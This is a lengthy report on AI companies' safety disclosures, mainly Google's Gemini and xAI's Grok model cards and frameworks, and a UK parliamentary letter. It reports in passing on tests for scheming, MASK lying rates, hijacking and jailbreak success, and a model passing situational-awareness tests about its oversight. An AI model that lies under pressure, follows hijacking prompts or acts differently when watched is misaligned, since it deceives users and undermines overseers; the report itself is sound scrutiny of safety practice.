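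The main new material was on external testing. Google had given independent groups access to the model "for a number of weeks", with the option of turning its safety filters down or off. Google paid the groups, which designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently but had no access to the model's internals. Google's specialists then rated the severity of the groups' findings.

One group of subject experts posed as people planning a chemical or biological attack and graded the resulting plans for scientific and practical feasibility. They found the model's information often accurate but its steps "too broad and high level" to enable an attack. Another group found the answers on radiological and nuclear topics accurate but not detailed enough to act on. The cybersecurity testers found the model markedly more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro. A group that tested for scheming, in which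 a model secretly pursues its own goals, found it about as capable of this as other models and thought that capability insufficient to cause catastrophic harm. Google described the tests for risks to democracy and from radicalisation but not the results, saying only that it had passed the findings to the relevant teams.

These summaries partly answered the complaint that Google said too little about outside scrutiny. But the groups had tested Preview (05-06), which Google DeepMind released on 6 May, six weeks after the public first got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The findings could therefore hardly have informed the decision to release the model in March. They also did not cover the version that Google declared final in June, and Google acknowledged that the groups "did not test the final model candidate".

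The versions differed noticeably. In Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605*, Tim Duffy compared benchmark scores and concluded that the May version had improved at coding at the expense of other abilities, while the early June version seemed to reverse this. The same kind of mismatch between tested and released versions had embarrassed OpenAI over o1, although Google disclosed it in the report. Google's own tests for deceptive behaviour had the same weakness, because Google had run them on the March version.

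Google still did not say which governments, if any, had tested the model. It described a general practice of engaging outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body", for models with new capabilities or much better performance. It listed "civil society and commercial organizations" as testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not mention a government. A reader could reasonably infer that a government body had tested the model, but could not tell which one, when, or what it found.

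By the end of June, Google's documents had addressed this complaint less than any other from that spring. It came up again in August, when British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Nolan reported. The date on which UK AISI received the model became part of that dispute.

### Smaller models and Meta's Llama 4

In mid-April Google had also promised a report "soon" on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, and by the end of the month it had disclosed unfavourable results. According to *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the model produced 4.1% more unsafe text than its predecessor in Google's tests, and 9.6% more unsafe responses to images. Google was planning to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls. The OECD found no report of actual harm, but parents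 deciding whether to let a child use Gemini would have wanted to know the results. The outside testers had not examined any of the Flash models, because Google reserved external testing for its most capable ones.

Meta drew similar criticism the same month over its safety report for Llama 4. It had published the report by 9 April, within days of releasing the model, but Nolan and Kahn wrote that critics had faulted it for its "lack of length and detail". A week later they judged Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro to be about as long and detailed as Meta's report.

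Meta did better than Google on timing. But Google had announced two further documents and went on to publish the results its critics wanted, whereas Fortune's coverage mentions no such promise from Meta. There was also reason to expect more from Meta at the outset, because anyone can download Llama 4 and modify it. Meta cannot add safeguards to copies that people already have, as Google can with a model that runs on its own servers. Bankston's worry about undocumented fine-tuned versions also applies more strongly to Llama 4, because people outside Meta can make such versions without the company knowing.

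## xAI's missed deadline and Grok 4's missing report, February to September 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took 42 days to publish a model card for Grok 4, compared with the 22 days Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI had never published a card for an earlier model. By the time the Grok 4 card appeared, the company had also missed its own deadline for finishing its safety framework.

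### The draft framework and the 10 May deadline

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so it owed the public a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It published a draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 10 February. The draft dealt with two dangers: malicious use, such as making biological weapons or attacking infrastructure, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It listed the tests that xAI might use for each.

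xAI left the limits blank. Beside each test it wrote "X%", followed by an example such as 15%, and it put off choosing the real limits for malicious use to a later version. It described its plans for loss of control as "not yet fully developed". The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover any Grok model that people could use or that xAI was already building.

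The draft met the Seoul deadline but did much less than the companies had promised there. That promise included setting risk thresholds that would trigger specific safeguards, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Midas Project is a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their published safety policies.

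xAI promised an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May. The Midas Project pointed out publicly that the date had passed, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* on 14 May. A generous reader could have allowed xAI ten more days, because it had dated a nearly identical second draft (2025) 20 February and repeated the three-month promise in it. xAI missed that date too. It published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days after the original deadline.

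### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Musk told viewers of the launch that it was smarter than almost all graduate students "in all disciplines simultaneously", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team did not mention this in their hour-long demonstration.

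xAI did not publish a system card for Grok 4 either. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company did not respond when asked whether a card existed or would be published. It also notes that xAI had not joined the White House commitments, which contain the clearest promise to report on each new model. Critics could still cite the Seoul commitments, which promise transparency about risk assessments in looser terms. xAI's own draft gave them little support, because in it the company wrote only that it "may publish" test results. The draft did not cover Grok 4 at all if xAI was already developing the model in February.

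Researchers at rival companies made the sharpest complaints. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He objected that xAI had published neither a system card nor any results from tests for dangerous abilities. He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also criticised Grok's "companion mode", which he thought amplified the worst existing problems of emotional dependence on chatbots.

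Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major AI companies. He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. He also pointed to behaviour users were discovering for themselves, such as Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

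xAI did explain that last problem. The company said that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. This was useful disclosure, but it came after the public had found the fault.

### Were the rivals a fair source?

Barak and Marks worked for companies that stood to gain from a competitor's embarrassment, and their own industry's record was poor. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, but argued that they "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before release and document what they find, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. But OpenAI had refused to write a system card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier.

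Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". His motives can't be verified, but his main complaint was that xAI had not published a card, which anyone could confirm. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, had made the same complaint on his blog. Willison thought xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok.

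Outside testing also gave some support to the claim that Grok 4 was poorly safeguarded. An anonymous researcher on LessWrong tested it and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, warns on its *Grok 4* page that the model did worse in Microsoft's safety and jailbreak tests than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way. Microsoft has a commercial reason to speak well of a model it sells, but it is also a large investor in OpenAI.

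The rivals had less basis for suggesting that xAI might not have tested the model at all, because they could not see the company's internal work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, called that suggestion "false". He said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. As an adviser to xAI, he was not neutral either, and the public could not check who was right until the company published something.

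### The card and framework of 20 August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and its finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) both carry the date 20 August. In the card, xAI reported results for misuse, for tendencies such as lying and flattery, and for "dual-use" abilities, which can serve both legitimate research and weapons development.

The results gave Hendrycks's account some support because they included the kind of test he had described. But xAI did not say when it ran the tests, so the results do not show that it tested Grok 4 before release.

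The most serious finding was in biology, where xAI wrote that Grok 4's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". On a test of practical virology problems, where experts average 22.1%, it scored 60% through the API and 71% in the consumer version. xAI said it had therefore added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It disclosed the scores and the filters only after the public had been using the model for six weeks.

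xAI also reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of plainly harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. These figures describe the product as it stood in August. xAI credited much of the result to safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a company gives a model before each conversation, and it seems to have added the instructions against misuse only that month. The card therefore says little about how the model behaved in July, when Barak and Marks were complaining about it.

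xAI could now fill in the blanks it had left in February. The table compares the draft's example limits with the scores in the card. Lower scores are safer, and the ranges cover the API and consumer versions.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology problems (VCT) | 15% | 60–71% |
| Finding mistakes in biology lab procedures (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 44–47% |
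| Hazardous knowledge of biology (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87–88% |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | 30% | 43% |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 43% |

Grok 4 was within only the last of these limits, which was also the only one xAI kept. xAI did not explain why it dropped the others. This may be less bad than it looks, because the example limits were strange from the start. In the draft, xAI suggested a limit of 65% on the biology knowledge test while noting that GPT-4, a much older model, scored 82.2%. xAI may have meant the limits for a model with its safeguards on, but it measured Grok 4's dual-use abilities with them off.

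The framework added one new limit, under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry that xAI had written with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also names five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning an attack to getting round controls on supplies, and says Grok must not give detailed help with any of them.

Within two days, xAI had removed some of the most useful evidence from the card. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the first version credited UK AISI with some of the testing. UK AISI had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other models on the market, and that it was less capable at hacking than professionals. On 21 or 22 August, xAI deleted the institute's name and the paragraph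 on its findings but left the card's date unchanged. It kept the reassuring conclusion about hacking and attributed it to "third-party testing".

The July criticism probably influenced the model card more than the framework, which xAI had been promising since February. The card was xAI's first, appeared about five weeks after the complaints, and included the kind of results Barak and Marks had asked for. But xAI published it on the same day as the framework, so it may have planned the two together.

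### Why Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful"

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, thought the framework would reduce risk very little. He objected mainly to xAI's limit for loss of control, which a model meets if it lies in less than half of its answers on MASK.

MASK tests a model on the same question twice, once under pressure to lie and once neutrally. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. MASK then repeats the question without the role. If the two answers conflict, the first counts as a lie.

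Stein-Perlman argued that this measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model with such goals might behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. He also thought a limit of 50% was far too lenient even as a standard for honesty, because evasions and refusals do not count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied 63% of the time and told the truth only 14% of the time.

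He found the limit on weapons questions more sensible but still inadequate, because xAI did not say whether it applied to jailbreak attempts, and a fixed list of questions cannot show what a persistent attacker would get. He also doubted the card's figures because, after xAI published them, Grok 4 still answered his direct request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin, though it later began to refuse.

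xAI also claimed in the framework that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor, such as a criminal group, from stealing critical information about its models. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, and xAI offered no evidence for it. The following week, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code base.

Stein-Perlman did see some value in xAI's plan to track how much of its code its models were writing. He said xAI had not replied to his criticism and that he had heard no disagreement from anyone else. The framework also had a merit he did not mention. Its honesty limit was a number, so outsiders could tell when xAI broke it.

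### Grok Code Fast 1

Within a week, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, listed a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK for the new programming model, above the framework's limit of 50%.

xAI acknowledged that the model had lied more than Grok 4 and thought its safety training might be partly responsible, since it taught the model to answer anything that was not clearly harmful. It did not mention the limit. The company wrote that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the score did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also considered the model low-risk because its dual-use abilities were weaker than Grok 4's.

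xAI's argument has some merit, because a coding tool that plays along with a role about a zoo is not an obvious danger. But xAI had made the limit a condition for releasing a model, with no exception for coding tools. Earlier in the same card, it had also said that it ran the tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher argues that xAI has the risk backwards, because loss of control is arguably a greater concern with a model that carries out tasks by itself.

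Stein-Perlman pointed out the breach at the end of the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He considered the limit nearly meaningless as a measure of safety, so he was not claiming that the model was dangerous. He told The Information, which covered the breach at the end of September, that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". However, xAI had published the score itself, in the model card that Stein-Perlman cited as evidence.

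### Later Grok models

xAI kept publishing cards. By August 2026 it had produced them for at least six models after Grok 4, but it had also changed how it measured honesty and what it did with the result.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47%, or 63% without reasoning |
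| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% (new scoring) |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.9% (new scoring) |

The dates for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 come from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The Grok 4 Fast scores come from Microsoft's page for *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and the Grok 4.1 score comes from Gallagher. Grok 4 Fast was within the limit only when it reasoned before answering, and Grok 4.1 Thinking was within it by one point.

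On 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its framework with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it updated in June 2026.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was more informative than the first card in some ways. It described automated tests in which the model faced pressure to misbehave, and it reported an unflattering result: Grok 4.20 was more likely than Grok 4 to go along with misuse when its system prompt encouraged it. Readers who compared the card with the one for Grok 4 could find others. The share of malicious multi-step tasks that the model carried out had risen from 14% to 30%, and the success rate of attempts to hijack it from 2% to 33%. xAI did not draw attention to either change, and differences in how it ran the tests may explain part of them.

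The card included less about outside scrutiny than the original Grok 4 card had before xAI cut its passage on UK AISI. xAI mentioned outside evaluators, who had tested only an early version of the model, but did not name them or report their findings.

In 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI. As SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, former OpenAI staff and several nonprofits argued in a letter, covered by WIRED, that xAI's poor safety record could complicate investors' view of the combined company. Steven Adler, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-4.1, co-founded one of the groups that signed. Despite the cards, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

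The next flagship model, Grok 4.5, again came out before its model card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI launched it on 8 July, and Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) noted that it had no safety documentation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days after the launch, compared with a delay of 42 days for Grok 4.

SpaceXAI wrote that the card's main purpose was to describe what the model could do. The company had also stopped counting an answer on MASK as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. That correction is reasonable, as the zoo example shows, but it means the new score of 0.67% is not comparable with the earlier ones. The company now called the score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", whereas a year earlier it was not supposed to release a model that failed the test.

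SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and the model card has the same date. About half of the 41 pages of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cover skills such as coding, office work and engineering. When the company revised the card five days later, it added a dated list of changes, which it had not done when it deleted UK AISI's findings in 2025. The list includes corrections to results on hacking, self-harm and honesty, but not the original figures.

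## The UK parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind and what followed it

In an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro five months earlier. By the time of the letter, Google had published the model card, the dangerous-capability results and the technical report it had promised, but it still had not said which outside bodies had tested the model, or when.

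### How PauseAI UK gathered the signatures

PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, organised the letter. The group had been making the same case since at least June 2025. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* lists the alleged breaches and advertises a protest on 30 June, at which the group expected more than 100 people. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the event, outside the company's London office, as the group's biggest yet.

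PauseAI volunteers also emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. Nolan counted 60 signatories on the day of publication. The list on PauseAI's page has since grown to 63 people from more than ten political parties, and the page also lists four civil society organisations.

| Legislature | Signatories on the campaign's page |
|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 |
| House of Lords | 22, including two bishops |
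| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Senedd (Welsh Parliament) | 7 |

Only 14 of the 650 MPs signed the letter, and 27 of the signatories sat in the devolved legislatures. Press reports called the signatories "U.K. lawmakers", which could suggest wider support at Westminster than the letter had. Although it drew support from many parties, it had very little influence in the Commons, where a government would have to pass any law on the subject.

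The signatories included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. Lord Browne warned of a race to deploy powerful AI without safeguards if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron wrote that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to "know the identity of those who have tested it".

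### The charges and the demands

Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments requires Google to explain outsiders' role in testing its models, and the signatories' main charge was that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without doing so. They objected that no safety report accompanied the release, that the first model card had no real detail on external evaluations, and that Google would not tell journalists whether UK AISI had tested the model. They also cited the promises to test models before deploying them and to be publicly transparent about the process.

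PauseAI argued this more carefully in a background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It accused Google of breaking only the "spirit" of paragraph I, on risk assessment, by publishing its first report almost a month after the release and leaving out external testing. It said Google had "explicitly" broken only paragraph VIII, because the company had not said whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

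The letter was somewhat out of date. The signatories complained about the "minimal" card of April but did not mention the 17-page version that replaced it, which PauseAI dates to 28 April, or the June technical report, in which Google summarised outside groups' findings. PauseAI acknowledged these documents in its background paper but objected that none of them named the testers or stated whether governments had tested the model. The signatories also wrote that Google would be "among the first" to abandon the Seoul standards, although OpenAI had released Deep Research without a system card seven weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

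They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

- define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety reports on all its future models
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups are testing the model, with the exact dates of their tests

These demands all go beyond the wording of the Seoul commitments. By asking for new promises as well as complaining about old ones, the letter's signatories partly conceded that the original text had gaps.

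### Google's reply and UK AISI's access

Google DeepMind denied any breach. A spokesperson told TIME, which first reported the story, that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

When TIME pressed Google for details, the company disclosed some that it had withheld since April. Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

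Google's reply had described the checks as part of its "development process", which most people would take to mean that UK AISI had seen the model before the public did. The admission means that the institute could not have warned Google about a dangerous ability in time to stop the release. TIME did not learn on what date the institute received the model or what it found.

The other outside testing Google has described also seems to have come late, because the groups in its June report tested a version from 6 May. The unnamed group in that report that looked for scheming was probably Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception.

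Earlier access was clearly possible, since the institute had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

TIME's account also weakens Google's defence that the March release was only experimental. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that such releases were limited. But days earlier Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The signatories' view that Google had deployed the model is therefore hard to dispute.

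Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, asked how much of Google's huge investment in AI was going into public safety. The company did not address this question in its statement.

Neither TIME nor Fortune quoted a response from the British government. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, the government was reported in February 2025 to have delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to align more closely with the Trump administration. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation.

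### Did Google break its word?

Some of the letter's critics were people who want more AI safety work. They pointed out that the Seoul text calls for companies to report publicly on their models but sets no deadline. They thought Google was being singled out, since Meta and xAI disclosed far less and Google was at worst third among the leading companies at publishing test results. They also objected to the letter's implication that every report must be ready on release day, which might lead a company to rush its tests and force safety staff to work on the wrong things. One critic preferred a deadline of a month after release, and thought most of the danger came from models that companies use internally, which a rule about public releases would miss.

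The letter's defenders replied that people naturally expect such a report on release, and that if Google meant to publish within two months, it could have said so when it signed. They said the lateness concerned them mainly because they took it as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release, and Google had promised to test before release.

Miller told TIME that PauseAI was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because it was close by. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory still has its headquarters in London. Defenders added that British politicians have the most influence over a company based in Britain, and that Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety, whereas few people knew about Google's lapse. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a target, but they mean that the letter is not evidence that Google was the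 worst offender. OpenAI's refusal to write any card for GPT-4.1 was arguably a larger omission. TIME's article mentioned xAI but wrongly said that it had yet to release a safety report for Grok 4. xAI's model card is dated nine days before the letter.

The strength of the charge depends on which paragraph of the commitments is applied. Under paragraph I, companies should consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate". PauseAI's background document omits "internal and" when quoting this sentence, which makes external testing sound more obligatory than it is. Google said it had tested the model internally, and the commitments give UK AISI no right to see an American company's models early. Sending the model to the institute late was therefore not a clear breach, and "spirit" was the right word for PauseAI to use. Failing to test for dangerous abilities before 25 March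 would have been much more serious, but the signatories could not show that this had happened, and Google did not publish the dates that would have settled the question.

The charge under paragraph VIII was strong in April, when Google did not answer reporters who asked directly about UK AISI. It was weaker by August, because Google's June report had mentioned "a government body" among the outsiders it generally uses. The paragraph covers how outsiders help assess the risks of a company's "AI models", in the plural, so Google could argue that a general description was enough. The remaining complaint was about names and dates. The wording does not clearly require these, and Google gave TIME several of the names.

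After reading PauseAI's background document, one of the letter's critics conceded that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but he did not much care about those commitments.

### Gemini 3 Pro: on time, with unnamed testers

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, its next flagship, on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the letter. Google DeepMind's model card index gives the same date for the model's card. The index shows when each card was last updated, so the first version came out on or before that date.

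The card had a section on severe risks from the start, whereas readers had waited weeks for one on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also linked to a longer document from the same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability level. In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result was again over the alert threshold, but the model completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer, harder set.

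On weapons, Google reported that later analysis had settled a question left open in August, confirming that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the critical level for helping someone cause mass casualties. Deep Think had passed the alert threshold for that level, but Google put Gemini 3 Pro below that threshold. The new model was not obviously less knowledgeable, since it did notably better than Deep Think on a set of questions about planning gene cloning and about as well on practical virology. Part of the explanation is that Google changed its framework in September 2025 to consider the harm a model is likely to add in the real world, instead of looking mainly at its abilities. The change, which Google disclosed, may well give a better measure, but it also means that a rating can improve without the model becoming any safer.

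This time, outside groups did their testing earlier, on a version that preceded the final model. Google wrote that their findings "informed the CCL determination", its decision on whether the model had reached a critical level. The comparable tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro had come too late to inform the decision about that model. Google acknowledged the difference between versions and said that the final model was not materially more capable than the version tested.

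The groups' main findings on weapons were:

- **Chemical and biological:** the model might save time for users with technical training, but it gave others little help and sometimes set them back.
- **Radiological and nuclear:** the model had "moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest grade on a scale of four, and its answers were not complete or practical enough to help much.

Google attributed these findings only to "the third party evaluator(s)", which left it unclear whether one group or several had done the work. A reader of thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, did not understand why Google would leave the names out, and hoped that the testers included government institutes but saw "nothing to verify that". The reader also argued that named testers could confirm the basic facts as soon as a model came out, even if their full reports took longer. According to the AI Agent Index,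 a survey of AI products hosted by MIT, Google also mentions outside testers for the Gemini app without naming them.

The report names one outside organisation, Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory to see whether AI models help novices with biological work more than the internet does. Google used the preliminary results, but the trial had included Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the new model.

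Three weeks later, on 11 December, Google named some of its testers in a blog post. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a research agreement between Google DeepMind and UK AISI, and mentioned near the end that "Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and more" test the company's models, including Gemini 3. Google had given TIME the same three names in August. The post gives no dates for their work and does not show which groups produced which findings in the report.

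Isaac and Larter also wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with UK AISI to test its "most capable models" since the institute began in November 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro would fit that description, but the institute received it late. They did not say whether the institute had received Gemini 3 before its release, which was the obvious question after TIME's report.

The agreement is mostly about research. Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with UK AISI and to publish joint reports. The two planned to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI affects people emotionally, and how it might affect the economy. The announcement contains no promise of access before each release. The agreement brings UK AISI closer to the company and may give it earlier access in practice, but it gives the public no way to check.

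Other developers have been more forthcoming about their testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one company, including UK AISI and its American counterpart, and describes what each examined. The longest any of them had the model before release was two to three weeks. This is close to the level of detail the parliamentarians had asked for, though it lacks exact dates. Google also can't easily claim confidentiality, because it has already given a magazine the names of three of its testers.

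### The Deep Think dispute of February 2026

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own model card, dated 1 August 2025. In Gemini 3, Deep Think became a setting that uses much more computing power on a question, and Google did not give it a separate card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) instead includes two short statements that tests in Deep Think mode gave results "consistent with" those for the ordinary model.

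It is not clear when Google wrote those statements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, Google was still testing Deep Think for safety and had not fully released it. Google may have finished some of the tests early, or it may have added the statements later without changing the card's date, which the index still lists as 18 November.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded Deep Think to its top-tier subscribers and to selected researchers and businesses. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no safety results with the upgrade.

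Google's framework calls for a new risk assessment when a version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published one. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google said that it had also run "additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. It said that the framework had not required these tests and that it would share the results soon.

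Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. He thought it would be "nuts" not to produce one after such a jump in ability. He also worried about incentives, because companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny that a company could escape by disclosing nothing.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong problem. He argued that a model's abilities now depend heavily on how much computing power someone spends on each question, and that anyone with enough money could already build a system around an existing model that was much more capable than Deep Think. He wanted companies to test from the start what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing, so that the first assessment would already cover most of what a product like Deep Think could add.

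Brown's proposal is a good one, but it doesn't help Google much. If Google had not tested Gemini 3 Pro with that much computing power, its old results could not show what the new Deep Think could do. A packaged product also makes such abilities available to people who could not build the system themselves. In any case, the argument depended on the underlying model being the same, and it seems not to have been.

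On 19 February, a week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher concluded that the new Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which would mean that Google's first answer to the Midas Project was wrong. Subscribers had apparently been using an unannounced model for seven days, while Google responded to questions about its safety by citing tests of an older one.

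Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below the alert thresholds for weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend). It passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but did not reach the critical level. Deep Think mode did not make the model better at hacking, even with a great deal of computing power. Once Google counted the extra cost, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it.

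Google is unlikely to have run all of those tests in the week between the two releases, so it probably already had most of the results on 12 February. That fits its second answer better than its first and makes the delay harder to excuse. The delay was much shorter than the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 2025 Google openly said that the documents were still to come, whereas this time it first said that the existing ones were sufficient.

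### Gemini 3.1 Pro's short card

The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card came out on time but was less informative than the previous model's documents. It does not mention outside testers. Google referred readers to its three-month-old report on Gemini 3 Pro, a weaker model, for more detail on the evaluations.

Some of the findings deserved more explanation. On a set of AI research tasks where a score of 1 matches a good human solution, the model averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, about half the 94 seconds the human solution took. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of "situational awareness" that no earlier model had passed consistently. These tests measure whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances, such as how closely people are overseeing it.

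Google said that the model was too inconsistent on its other situational awareness tests to trigger an alert, and that its average on the research tasks was still below the threshold. Both judgements may be right, but they rest on thresholds that Google sets itself, and an outside group's view would have been most useful on these results. The company's framework lets it decide whether to seek one, since Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties only "where required or appropriate".

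### A definition of deployment

Google came closest to granting one of the signatories' requests on 17 April 2026, in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which counts any release outside the company as an external deployment. The letter's definition was narrower and covered only models the public could use. Under its own policy, Google could no longer treat a release as less than a deployment by calling it "experimental".

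The definition specifies when Google must assess a model's risks, but not when it must publish the results. Under this version, Google could release a model and its documents as it did in March 2025 without breaking any rule on publication, as long as it had done the tests.

There is also little sign that the letter caused the change, which came almost eight months later. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the new version clearer about when and how the company reassesses updated models, and connected this to the company's legal obligations. Those obligations are a more likely motive than an open letter. The Deep Think dispute, which was about the same question and took place two months before the change, may also have had some influence.

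### Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4 Argon

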